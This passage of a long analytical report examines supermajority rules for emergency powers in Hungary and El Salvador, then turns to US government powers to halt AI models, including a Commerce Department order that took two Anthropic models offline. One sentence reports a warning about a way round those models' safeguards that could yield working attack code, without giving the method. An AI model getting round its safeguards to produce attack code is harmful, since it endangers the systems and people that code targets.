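The government also had a financial reason to let it end. Hungary was paying the European Union a fine of one million euros a day over its asylum rules. The day before the announcement, Euronews' *Expiring emergency migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) reported that Brussels and Budapest were discussing whether the fine could end if two temporary migration laws lapsed, although experts doubted that this would satisfy the EU's Court of Justice. Magyar called the fine unfair and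 promised a new system by the end of the year that would protect the border and comply with EU law. By early December the government had apparently not announced what would follow the extension.

A vote in parliament would probably not have changed the outcome, since Tisza had enough seats to win it. But ministers would have had to defend the extension in the chamber, as even the Orbán government had to do every 180 days for the state of danger.

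### The Sixteenth and Seventeenth Amendments

In June parliament adopted the Sixteenth Amendment, which limits prime ministers to eight years in office. It counts any time served since 2 May 1990, so it already excludes Orbán, who had served about twenty years. He is the only person it currently excludes, according to *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), an article in the pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet. Orbán commented, "It doesn't affect me, it's about me." The Warsaw think tank OSW also treats the limit as retroactive in *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). The limit will also bar Magyar from 2034 if he stays in office that long, unless a two-thirds majority repeals it first.

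The Seventeenth Amendment went much further. Its main changes were these:

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| President of the republic | The sitting president's term ends the day after the amendment takes effect. Parliament elects a successor for at most five years, until a new constitution takes effect |
| Constitutional Court | Judges must retire at 70. The court may elect its own president and review more laws on taxes and the budget |
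| Members of parliament | Nobody may stand again after twelve years or three terms |
| Courts | Judges can start the recall of the heads of the supreme court and the national judicial office |
| Cardinal acts | Fewer laws need a two-thirds vote |
| State assets | A new office recovers and protects public property |
| Budget | The Fiscal Council loses its veto |

Magyar announced the amendment on Saturday 4 July. On Monday 6 July, Bálint Ruff, the minister who runs the Prime Minister's Office, asked parliament to treat it as urgent. Népszava's *Sürgősséggel tárgyalhatnak az Alaptörvény tizenhetedik módosításáról* (2026) reports that he wanted the general debate held the next day, with changes to the text allowed only until the debate closed. Parliament adopted the amendment on 13 July.

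The vote was 139 to 6 with no abstentions, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. The Fidesz alliance stayed away, and the six votes against match the number of seats held by Mi Hazánk. Because the rule counts all members, the boycott did not change the number of votes the government needed, which was 133, six fewer than it received. Blocking the amendment would have taken 67 members. The opposition parties had 58, so they would have needed nine Tisza members to join them.

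President Tamás Sulyok still had to sign the text that removed him. If he refused, the government planned to start removal proceedings against him for breaching the constitution, according to Népszava's *Akár már a jövő héten megszűnhet Sulyok Tamás államfői megbízatása* (2026). He gave way, and his term ended on 19 July.

Fidesz says the amendment also ended the terms of five constitutional judges early. If electing a judge still takes two-thirds of all members, Tisza can choose the replacements alone, just as Fidesz chose the judges they replace.

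The reduction in cardinal acts, by contrast, gives up some of the power that a two-thirds majority has over later governments. Molnár (2026), in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, reported in June that the laws on land, the central bank and the State Audit Office would lose their cardinal status. Tisza argued that such laws needlessly constrain governments without a two-thirds majority, which is hard to dispute for farmland or the audit office. Tisza could already amend any cardinal act, so it did not need the change for its current term, but a later Tisza government with fewer seats would benefit as much as any other.

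### The arguments over the amendments

The government says the Seventeenth Amendment restores democracy and the rule of law and is a temporary arrangement until the country has a new constitution. Magyar called Sulyok a "puppet" of Orbán. Fidesz had used votes it could win alone to fill important offices for long terms, and its appointees could obstruct a government that voters had elected to change course. Sadurski quotes the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who thinks Magyar can credibly claim a mandate to undo Orbán's entire project because he won more votes than Fidesz ever did.

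Fidesz accuses Tisza of building an autocracy. Its MP Balázs Hidvéghi told Infostart (*Hidvéghi Balázs*, 2026) that the changes were political revenge, tailored to particular people and applied retroactively. He said the government could have started ordinary removal proceedings if Sulyok had broken the law, but that Sulyok had not. Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026) reports that Fidesz gave the Venice Commission a document in October arguing that the limit on MPs restricts voters' choice and that the new assets office has very wide powers with too few ways to appeal.

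Fidesz used the same methods when it had the votes, so its indignation is hard to take at face value, but several of its points are sound. The age limit for judges is the easiest of these changes to defend, because it is a general rule that Hungary had applied before. Even so, applying it to judges in the middle of their terms changes who sits on the court. The limit on MPs covers all parties but affects them unequally. It first applies at the 2030 election, when by Magyar Nemzet's count it will exclude nobody in Tisza's group and half the members of the Fidesz and Mi Hazánk groups. Almost any such limit would affect a new party's rivals more, because a new party has few long-serving members, but Tisza could have counted only terms that began after the amendment.

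The clause on the president is the hardest to defend because it ends the sitting president's term without setting any rule for future presidents.

Groups that had criticised Orbán for years also objected to it. Digi24 reports that Amnesty International thought Sulyok had a right to a fair procedure, while Human Rights Watch found that the constitutional changes recalled the Fidesz era. Sadurski writes that Magyar has decided "to fight fire with fire" by using Fidesz's supermajority methods against Fidesz, and that it is not yet clear whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy.

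The lawyer András Baka, who was president of the Supreme Court until the Orbán majority cut his term short after he criticised its judicial reforms, considered Magyar's approach justified if it opened the way to a new constitutional order. His defence therefore depends on the new constitution being adopted. Baka also soon had a personal stake in the matter. He apparently succeeded Sulyok as president, since Index reported in November that he had dismissed the head of the president's office.

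Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission for its opinion on 29 May, while he was still in office. The commission first treated the case as urgent, then moved it to the ordinary procedure, which Magyar Nemzet regards as deliberately ignoring the matter. A delegation visited Budapest at the end of October, and the commission put the case on the agenda for its session of 11 and 12 December, where it was also due to answer questions from the Tisza government (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*). The commission's opinions are not binding, and this one was due nearly five months after Sulyok had left office.

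Tisza was not at risk of losing any vote in this dispute. The two-thirds rule gave the opposition no more influence over the Seventeenth Amendment than it had given Fidesz's opponents over the Fourth or the Ninth. If Tisza had won 120 seats, it would still have formed the government and could still have let the state of danger lapse. But it would have needed 13 outside votes to remove the president, so Fidesz's supermajority rules would have protected Fidesz's appointees.

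### An electoral law against two-thirds majorities

In July, Tisza's legal chief, Márton Melléthei-Barna, proposed a more proportional electoral system that would make two-thirds majorities like Tisza's own much less likely. Tüske (2026) reported in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* that the law would follow the new constitution and take a year and a half to two years.

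If all 199 seats had gone to the three parties in proportion to their 2026 list votes, Tisza would have had about 109. It would have governed comfortably, but in a full chamber it would have needed 24 outside votes to amend the constitution or extend a state of danger. This is only an illustration, because people and parties would have behaved differently under another system. Small parties, for instance, would have had less reason to withdraw.

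Magyar has been more reserved. He promised a new electoral law after the new constitution but would not rule out two-thirds majorities, according to Sereg (2026), *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit*. The European Parliament's rapporteur on Hungary wanted the reform sooner. The national election office had already made more than a hundred proposals, but they mostly concerned how elections are run and would not make the distribution of seats more proportional.

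At a conference in Budapest on 26 November, Melléthei-Barna said he personally would abolish winner compensation, even though it currently favours his party. He also no longer thought the electoral bill had to wait for the referendum on the constitution. On the 2026 figures, Tisza would have lost about six seats without the compensation but kept its two-thirds majority, so abolishing it alone would achieve little. He preferred an entirely new system, along with a further cut in the number of two-thirds laws so that a government with a smaller majority could still act. The two changes belong together because, if elections stop producing two-thirds majorities, every remaining cardinal act gives the opposition a veto. That veto would help protect the election rules, but it could also block changes to pensions.

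Fruzsina Gárdos-Orosz, a state secretary at the Justice Ministry, took a different view at the same conference. Infostart's *Új választási szabályokról beszélt a Tisza Párt frakcióvezető-helyettese* (2026) reports that she did not see a two-thirds majority as a problem in itself, but worried that only self-restraint can limit one under the present constitution. She wanted the new constitution to contain procedures and institutions that would work under any electoral system. Melléthei-Barna agreed that checks and balances were the main thing missing, but Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026) reports that he also believed Tisza was capable of self-restraint.

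Her approach seems safer, because a later majority could change the electoral law again. But she had not yet named the institutions she had in mind, and a party that won two-thirds of the seats could still remove any new safeguard unless the constitution also made amendments harder to pass.

### The new constitution in December 2026

The government was only beginning work on the new constitution at the end of the year. In October Magyar said that Ruff's office had finished a bill on the procedure and admitted that the timetable had slipped by perhaps a few weeks. A body above day-to-day party politics would oversee the work. Világgazdaság's *Magyar Péter bejelentette* (2026) reports that the president, universities and especially law faculties might help choose its members, but that parliament would decide who sat on it. On 2 December Magyar said the cabinet was discussing the launch that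 day. He expected the drafting to take at least a year and said a real constitution needed confirmation by referendum, according to Infostart's *Bejelentés* (2026). The procedural bill was due for public consultation the same week.

The referendum is the one step that Tisza might not manage with its own supporters alone. Under the current rules, it is valid only if at least half of all eligible voters, just over four million people, cast a valid vote. Tisza received about 3.4 million list votes in April, some 670,000 too few, and Fidesz and Mi Hazánk could urge their voters to stay at home. Magyar Nemzet's *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026) presents this as a serious risk to Magyar's plan. A boycott had no effect on the vote in parliament in July, but it could defeat the constitution in a referendum, much as low turnout invalidated Orbán's 2016 referendum on asylum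 seekers.

The referendum would also give Tisza a strong reason to negotiate the text with its opponents. But Magyar has only promised a referendum, and the Fundamental Law still allows two-thirds of all members to adopt a new constitution without one. In the 1990s the Socialists and Free Democrats also bound themselves to win support beyond their own majority, and their talks with the opposition ended without a new constitution.

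None of the plans reported by early December mentioned the emergency articles. Unless the new constitution changes them, the rules of November 2022 will continue to apply. In a full chamber, Tisza could then authorise its own government to extend a state of danger even if eight of its members voted no.

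## Why the two-thirds safeguard failed

From March 2020 to October 2025, the Hungarian parliament voted fourteen times to authorise emergency decrees, and the governing alliance never needed another party's support. Three of the four plausible explanations are problems with the rules around the vote: how elections distribute seats, how easily parliament can amend the constitution, and who appoints the judges and other officials who are supposed to intervene. The fourth is that the threshold never mattered much, because a disciplined majority can pass whatever laws it likes.

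### Half the votes, two-thirds of the seats

The founders wrote the two-thirds rules for a parliament of several medium-sized parties, but the electoral system kept producing one very large party. The table shows roughly how many seats the Fidesz alliance would have had if seats had been proportional to list votes, and how many votes it would then have needed from other parties to reach two-thirds of all members.

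| Election | Seats won | Seats in proportion to votes | Outside votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 263 of 386 | 204 | 54 |
| 2014 | 133 of 199 | 89 | 44 |
| 2018 | 133 of 199 | 98 | 35 |
| 2022 | 135 of 199 | 108 | 25 |

A 5% threshold like the current one would add some seats, because votes for parties below it would not count. People would also have voted differently under another system. But the gap is large in every row.

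The parliament elected in 2018 passed both the Coronavirus Act and the Ninth Amendment. If the alliance had held only about 100 seats, it could probably still have won the simple-majority vote on how long its decrees stayed in force, perhaps with a small partner. But in a full chamber it would have needed around thirty opposition votes to let decrees override any statute, and about as many to rewrite the emergency chapter of the constitution.

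For Hungary, this is the strongest of the four explanations, because a proportional system by itself would have forced the alliance to negotiate with other parties on every two-thirds vote after 2010.

Still, allocating seats in proportion to votes doesn't stop a party that wins two-thirds of the votes, which is roughly what happened in El Salvador in 2021. The electoral system also explains only how the alliance got its seats, not why the same number of seats was enough for everything else.

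### One threshold for emergencies and amendments

A party that can amend the constitution can also change its emergency rules. In Hungary, neither emergency votes nor constitutional amendments required more than a two-thirds majority, so a party with 133 seats could win any emergency vote or change the rule requiring it. A higher threshold for emergencies would not have helped by itself, because the alliance could have lowered it, just as it repealed the four-fifths rule on constitution-making in 2010.

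The alliance never lowered the threshold for extending a state of danger, and raised it in 2022. It used its power to amend other parts of the emergency chapter, for instance adding war in a neighbouring country to the permitted grounds. With only 110 seats, the government would have had to offer the opposition something in return for that change, as it did in 2016.

A four-fifths rule did stop the government on 23 March 2020, which seems to count against this explanation, but the alliance had enough votes to abolish that rule. Under the Fundamental Law, parliament adopts its house rules by two-thirds of the members present. The alliance lacked the time, since changing the house rules would hardly have been quicker than passing the bill by the slower route. A rule that the majority can repeal still restrains it for as long as the repeal takes, and that delay matters when a government wants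 to act within days but very little when it plans its extensions six months ahead.

Mészáros thinks the majority sometimes changed the constitution without formally amending it. In his reading of Article 53, parliament's only task in a state of danger was to authorise the government to extend its decrees. The permitted measures were those listed in the existing disaster law, and parliament could not pass a special law that went beyond them. He argues that the Coronavirus Act did go beyond them, and so in effect rewrote the constitution.

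This is open to dispute. Article 53 left the limits on decrees to a cardinal act, and the relevant section of the Coronavirus Act was also cardinal, so that section could be read as an ordinary change to those limits. But if Mészáros is right, the amendment threshold could protect the constitution only if a court was willing to enforce it.

### Judges, president and prosecutor

The vote in parliament was meant to be one of several checks, but by 2020 the alliance had chosen the president, the judges of the Constitutional Court and the chief prosecutor. The president can return a bill to parliament or send it to the court before signing it. The court can annul laws and decrees, and the chief prosecutor decides whether to charge officials who abuse their powers.

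President Áder signed the Coronavirus Act within two hours, according to Mészáros. Uitz notes that of the two newest constitutional judges, one had been president of the National Judiciary Council and the other of the competition authority. Both had made their careers close to the government, though this doesn't prove that they would side with it.

*When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine, 2022) offers a theory of how one party comes to control such checks. It uses the term "counter-majoritarian institutions" for rules and bodies that limit what a majority can do, including constitutional courts and supermajority requirements for amendments. In this theory, these institutions protect everyone as long as each party expects to be in opposition some day. But because institutions help choose each other's members, a party that gains a lasting advantage in one can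 use it to gain control of others.

Their main example is the US Senate, where the over-representation of small states increasingly favours the Republicans. The Senate confirms federal judges, so the advantage carries over to the courts. Their essay does not test the theory statistically. Hungary also differs from the United States, where a party has to work through several institutions with different electorates. Hungary's single chamber elected the president, the constitutional judges and the chief prosecutor, so a party that controlled it could fill all these posts as they became vacant.

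Independent judges probably would not have stopped rule by decree. In October 2010, before the alliance had replaced most of the Constitutional Court, the judges annulled a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay. Within weeks, parliament amended the constitution to put most tax and budget laws beyond the court's reach. Even judges willing to rule against the government could not stop a majority that could change their powers.

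Courts also tend to defer to governments in a crisis, even when their judges are independent. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* gives *Korematsu* (1944), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, as one example. An independent Hungarian court might well have annulled particular decrees, such as the one that delayed answers to freedom of information requests, but it probably would not have ended the emergency. The alliance's control of the court looks more like a consequence of its two-thirds majority than a separate cause of the failure.

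### What decree power added

A sceptic could accept all this and still think the emergency vote hardly mattered. In a parliamentary system the governing party passes the laws, and with two-thirds of the seats it can pass cardinal acts too, so the alliance could have enacted almost any of its decrees as a statute.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. In June 2020 parliament turned many emergency rules into ordinary law, and the government could declare the migration and medical emergencies without any vote. Governments elsewhere have used similar methods. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's president has issued numerous orders on the government's initiative, which together amount to undeclared rule by decree.

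But this leaves open Uitz's question of why Orbán wanted decree powers at all. A decree might have had the same content as a statute, but the government could adopt it much more easily.

| | Act of parliament | Emergency decree |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Members and the public can read the bill | The government need not publish a draft |
| Debate | Members can debate the text and propose changes | None |
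| Vote | Members vote on the text | The government decides |
| President | Can return the bill or send it to the Constitutional Court | No role |
| Reasons | Explanatory notes accompany the bill | The government almost never published any |
| Later review | The Constitutional Court can annul an act, which usually stays in force until the court rules | The court can annul a decree, but several lapsed before it ruled |

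The government could work faster by decree. Mészáros counts more than seventy decrees between the declaration of the state of danger and 1 May 2020. Parliament adopted nine ordinary acts in the thirty days after it passed the Coronavirus Act. Some of those acts were much longer than a typical decree, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Passing nine acts in a month also showed that parliament could work quickly when it had to, which weakens the case for such wide decree powers.

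Decrees also spared the alliance's own members from voting on individual measures. Parliament passed twelve authorisations up to the end of 2024, or about ninety decrees per vote by Horváth's count. In most cases the government had not yet written the decree when members voted. If the government had taken the vehicle tax from local councils by statute, members from the affected towns would have had to vote for that measure. Because it used a decree, they had voted only for emergency powers in general.

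The lack of a published draft made it harder to organise opposition. Protests stopped the bill on elected mayors in 2020, but the teachers' unions had no draft of the 2022 strike decree to protest against.

The alliance could therefore have obtained nearly the same laws without an emergency, as the sceptic argues, but it would have had to defend them one at a time. The threshold also mattered for changes that required a constitutional amendment, as the alliance found between 2015 and 2018.

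Debates about emergency powers usually focus on the declaration, which may be the wrong moment to focus on. Huq and Ginsburg's *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* distinguishes two ways democracies decline. "Authoritarian reversion" is a rapid collapse, for example through a coup or the sudden declaration of an emergency. "Constitutional retrogression" is a slow decline in competitive elections, freedom of speech and association, and the rule of law, through many small changes that may each look harmless or even justified.

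Hungary's parliament kept sitting and its courts stayed open, although in March 2020 many critics had expected a sudden decline. The damage came gradually, through decrees on matters such as strike rules, public hearings and lawsuits by local councils. A vote on whether there should be an emergency is a poor check on such decrees, because a member may believe the emergency is real and still object to one of them.

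### The mandate argument

Defenders of large majorities would say that the safeguard did not fail. Hungarians elected Fidesz four times in a row. In 2022, after two years of emergency government, they gave it more than half of the list vote and its largest share of seats since 2010. On this view, voters who give one party a two-thirds majority are choosing to end the other parties' power to block the government. A rule that still required the opposition's consent would give a veto to parties that voters had just rejected.

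The argument has force because institutions that limit a majority do dilute majority rule, as Helmke and Paine accept. In the traditional defence they describe, such limits make winners act with more restraint and give losers a reason to stay within the system. When Tisza removed the president in 2026, Magyar's supporters relied on the same argument Fidesz had used.

One reply is that the alliance's share of seats overstated its support, since fewer than half of voters had backed it in the 2018 election, which produced the parliament of March 2020. This is a fair point about 2014 and 2018, but not about 2022 or 2026, when the winner received more than half of the votes.

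A party that wins 100 seats in Hungary's parliament is entitled to govern. The two-thirds rule is meant instead to test whether anyone outside the government also believes that exceptional powers are necessary. The April 2018 election could not settle that, because voters were not deciding whether an epidemic justified rule by decree without an end date.

Voters can punish a government that abuses its powers only if the next election is fair. Huq and Ginsburg argue that a genuine election needs an uncertain result, a winner who takes office, and another election afterwards. These conditions depend on free speech, free association and neutral administration, all of which emergency powers can affect.

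The Hungarian record on this is mixed. Orbán relied on an emergency decree to send parents a letter about tax refunds before the 2022 election. Yet in 2026 the government lost an election held under a state of danger, and left office. This is the best evidence for the mandate view, although the defeat came six years after the 2020 act.

### El Salvador's state of exception

The mandate argument is strongest in El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele's party won about two-thirds of the vote in 2021 and a larger share in 2024.

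In late March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. Early on 27 March, the Legislative Assembly approved a state of exception, the country's constitutional emergency regime, with 67 of its 84 votes. The measure suspended detainees' rights to have a lawyer and to know why police had arrested them. It also extended the time police could hold someone before a court hearing from three days to fifteen.

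On paper, the Salvadoran constitution requires a stricter vote for this than Hungary's does. Suspending rights such as free movement takes two-thirds of all elected deputies, and suspending the protections for detainees takes three-quarters. A suspension lasts at most thirty days, but the Assembly can extend it with a new decree if the original causes remain.

The next table shows how far Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, was from the three-quarters threshold.

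| Assembly | Total seats | Nuevas Ideas | Three-quarters | Outside votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected 2021 | 84 | 56 | 63 | 7 |
| Elected 2024 | 60 | 54 | 45 | 0 |

In 2022 Nuevas Ideas had exactly two-thirds of the seats, so it could not reach the three-quarters needed for the detention measures on its own. But three small parties that usually voted with it held eight seats, one more than it needed. They didn't belong to a fixed electoral alliance, and the rule still formally required votes from other parties, but not from anyone likely to refuse. Since 2024 Nuevas Ideas has not needed even these partners. With 54 seats, it could also reach the top of Ackerman's escalating threshold, which is 80%, or 48 votes.

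The Assembly renewed the state of exception roughly every thirty days, about three dozen times by the spring of 2025. Deputies had to vote often because each renewal was so short, but the outcome was never in doubt.

El Salvador also helps test the explanations for Hungary. In 2021, Nuevas Ideas won about 66.5% of the votes and 66.7% of the seats, so the electoral system contributed almost nothing to its two-thirds majority. Before the 2024 election, the Assembly reduced its own size and changed the formula for distributing seats, and the party then won 90% of the seats with about 71% of the votes. The disproportionate system enlarged the party's majority only after the two-thirds safeguard had already failed.

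The new Assembly's majority captured other institutions far faster than Hungary's did. On 1 May 2021, the day the Assembly first sat, it dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general, and chose their replacements. When the state of exception began nearly eleven months later, a court appointed by this majority was responsible for reviewing it.

El Salvador's constitution was harder to amend than Hungary's, because two successive Assemblies had to approve any amendment. Nuevas Ideas controlled both the Assembly elected in 2021 and the next one. In January 2025 the party completed an amendment that lets a single Assembly change the constitution by a three-quarters vote. Requiring an election between the two votes delays a dominant party, but stops it only if it loses that election.

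The emergency's effects are large, though it is hard to say how much the suspension of rights contributed to each. Official figures show 1,147 homicides in 2021, 495 in 2022, 154 in 2023 and 114 in 2024. Homicides had already fallen steeply from more than 6,600 in 2015, and the recent figures leave out people killed by the security forces. Even so, the drop after 2022 is too large to dismiss and explains much of the government's popularity.

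By early 2025 the police and army had arrested more than 85,000 people, over one in a hundred inhabitants. Bukele said in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. By then, Salvadoran human rights groups had counted more than 300 deaths in custody.

The government's mandate was large enough to justify the emergency, if any mandate can. But the three-quarters rule protected people under arrest, who are few and often unpopular. The suspended rights were meant to help a court find out whether the police had arrested the right person, and a large majority for the government is very weak evidence either way.

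### Cross-national studies

Hungary and El Salvador are two cases in which a high threshold failed, so they cannot show how often such thresholds work. Studies that cover many more countries measure other features of emergency powers.

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* compares 351 constitutions, past and present. It scores six features of each: who can declare an emergency, who must approve it, what grounds are allowed, whether the government can dissolve parliament, whether it can suspend rights, and whether it can censor the media or seize property. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more power for the executive. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31.

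Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71, which suggests an unusually powerful executive. Yet the same study sorts constitutions into six groups and puts Hungary's in the "strong legislature" group, with those of El Salvador, West Germany and South Africa. According to the study, this group is less clearly defined than most of the others. Where a constitution has several emergency regimes, the score reflects the one that gives the government the most power. In Hungary that was probably the state of danger, which the government could declare without a vote.

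Neither result captures what happened in Hungary after 2020. The study covers only the text of constitutions, so it leaves out emergency powers created by statute, such as Hungary's migration emergency. It also records who must approve an emergency but not how many votes are required, so its scores don't distinguish approval by 51% of a parliament from approval by 80%. According to the study, the required majorities should "ideally" count as well.

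Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, used these scores to test whether emergency powers save lives. They examined natural disasters from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries, each covering one country in one year. They chose natural disasters because governments do not cause them. They also took account of how many people each disaster affected, the country's income and its type of government.

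They expected governments with more emergency powers to save more lives, but found that more people died under them. A one-standard-deviation increase in a government's powers score (about 0.18 points) corresponds to roughly 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. The ease of declaring an emergency had no significant overall effect on deaths.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible reason for the extra deaths is that governments use disasters as a pretext to extend their power. Their results support this only in part. If abuse of emergency powers caused the deaths, the effect should be stronger when the government had declared an emergency. They found no significant difference, although they warn that these estimates are imprecise.

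They also report that human rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare. But in their main table of side effects, the estimates of how this changes with the size of a disaster are not significant for either human rights measure. The earlier research they summarise on repression is also divided. One study found less repression in countries with emergency clauses, while another found more abuses where the clauses restricted the executive more tightly.

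Two versions of a study by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, both covering sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, deal more directly with democratic decline. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), puts the figure at 75%.

The figure rose from 59% to 75% for the same number of countries and the same years, which suggests that the size of the effect depends quite heavily on how one measures it. The direction is the same in both editions, but that doesn't establish the cause, because governments that already want to weaken democracy may also be more likely to declare emergencies. The first edition allowed for this when it compared an emergency to a fever, which can be both a symptom of an illness and a danger in itself.

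Some evidence suggests that shared power helps democracies last. Helmke and Paine cite a survey of democracies from 1975 to 2015, which found that they were more likely to survive where institutions constrained the government. These institutions include much more than vote thresholds, however, and stable democracies may find it easier to keep such institutions.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a vote threshold. To do that, researchers would have to compare governments just above a threshold with governments just below it, as one can compare the Fidesz alliance when it held 133 seats and when it held 131. They could start with the dataset introduced in Rooney's *Emergency powers in democratic states* (2019), which covers the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. They would also need to know the required majority and the government's seat count at each vote.

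## Emergency powers over AI and the votes that control them

In December 2026, a government would rarely need a vote before taking an AI model offline. American and EU officials can act without one, and British ministers can act first but need Parliament's approval within about a week. The two-thirds rule in the United States, the veto override that Ackerman described, makes the power harder to end, because Congress needs that majority to end it over the president's veto. Three bills before Congress would allow or order a halt to AI systems or data centres, and none requires a supermajority to start or prolong the halt.

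### The letter that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, even an employee in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports that another company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards that could let users produce working attack code. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

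The restriction applied "until further notice", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Nobody declared an emergency, and Congress did not vote. Lutnick relied on the 2018 export control statute and his department's regulations. Mayer Brown's lawyers consider this new because the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and because it had told companies in three earlier opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said the same standard would stop almost all new releases by leading developers.

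On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. These were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and they were a sensible group to start with. But within two weeks the executive had caused a company to withdraw a model from the public and then decided who could use it again.

Congress could cancel such an order by statute, but if the president vetoed the statute, overriding the veto would require two-thirds of those voting in each house. The same is true of every power that Congress grants by simple majority without an end date.

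### The US termination rule

Congress tried to avoid this problem in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Declaring an emergency under the Act lets the president use special powers granted by other statutes. LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* explains that Congress could originally end the emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in an immigration case that such resolutions could not bind the executive. Congress must now pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency over the president's objection takes a two-thirds vote in each house instead of a simple majority.

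Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can extend an emergency without a vote in Congress. PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense* explains that an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding ninety days, the president publishes a notice and tells Congress that it will continue. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO, counts more than forty emergencies in force, the oldest from 1979.

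The Act also provides that every six months each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency, according to the official text published by GovInfo. Congress has treated this review as optional. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a report by Congress's research staff, found that a Senate committee held two such reviews in 1980. It found no public record of another attempt to end an emergency until 2005.

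By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced sixteen resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law, in 2023. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 to end President Trump's border emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn. Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override him, seven votes short.

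The Act does help opponents in one respect, by setting deadlines for committees and floor votes so that a simple majority can bring a resolution to a decision. But each house can change these deadlines. In 2019 the House suspended them for the border emergency until the end of that Congress. In February 2026 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, tried to block a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, and failed only because some of his own members rebelled. AP (2026) reported that the House then voted 219 to 211 to end that emergency, with six Republicans in favour. Trump warned that Republicans who voted against tariffs would suffer at the next election.

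Such threats make a two-thirds majority harder to reach than it looks from the seat count. In January 2026 the House failed to override vetoes of two local infrastructure projects that Congress had approved unanimously. Some Republicans did not want to anger the president over a bill that would help one state, according to AsiaOne's *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*.

The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but their majorities are too small to end an emergency alone if the president vetoes the attempt. If everyone votes, they will need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

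The most useful power over AI that a president gains by declaring an emergency probably comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. If the threat comes largely from abroad, the Act lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. President Biden used it in August 2023 to restrict American investment in China, after declaring an emergency over the country's progress in advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The Act does not cover a purely domestic business, but large AI developers have foreign customers and investors.

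### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies, including American AI developers, to accept government contracts and prioritise them over other work if he considers this necessary for national defence. He doesn't have to declare an emergency, but he must also find that the material concerned is scarce and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

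In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use or lose its government contract. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have forced the company to supply a model without its built-in safety limits, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. The Biden administration had used it more modestly in 2023, in an order requiring AI companies to share safety test results, which Trump later repealed.

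Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* reports that agencies could not award new priority contracts during the second lapse, although existing ones continued. In December 2025 Congress extended the powers to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

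An extension is an ordinary act of Congress, but ending Senate debate on one usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 members. This is the closest the United States comes to requiring a supermajority to continue an emergency power, and a party with 56 seats cannot reach it alone. But the Senate made the rule itself, and a simple majority can change it in practice, as happened for nominations in 2013 and 2017. The 60-vote rule is therefore no more secure than Hungary's four-fifths rule on constitution-making was in 2010.

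A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The committee approved it by 41 votes to 0. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the new condition could restrict the president. The restriction would be slight, because he could declare a national emergency himself without a vote, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end it over his veto. The bill would also let the government make larger purchases and subsidies under the Act without the act of Congress they now require.

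### Britain and the European Union

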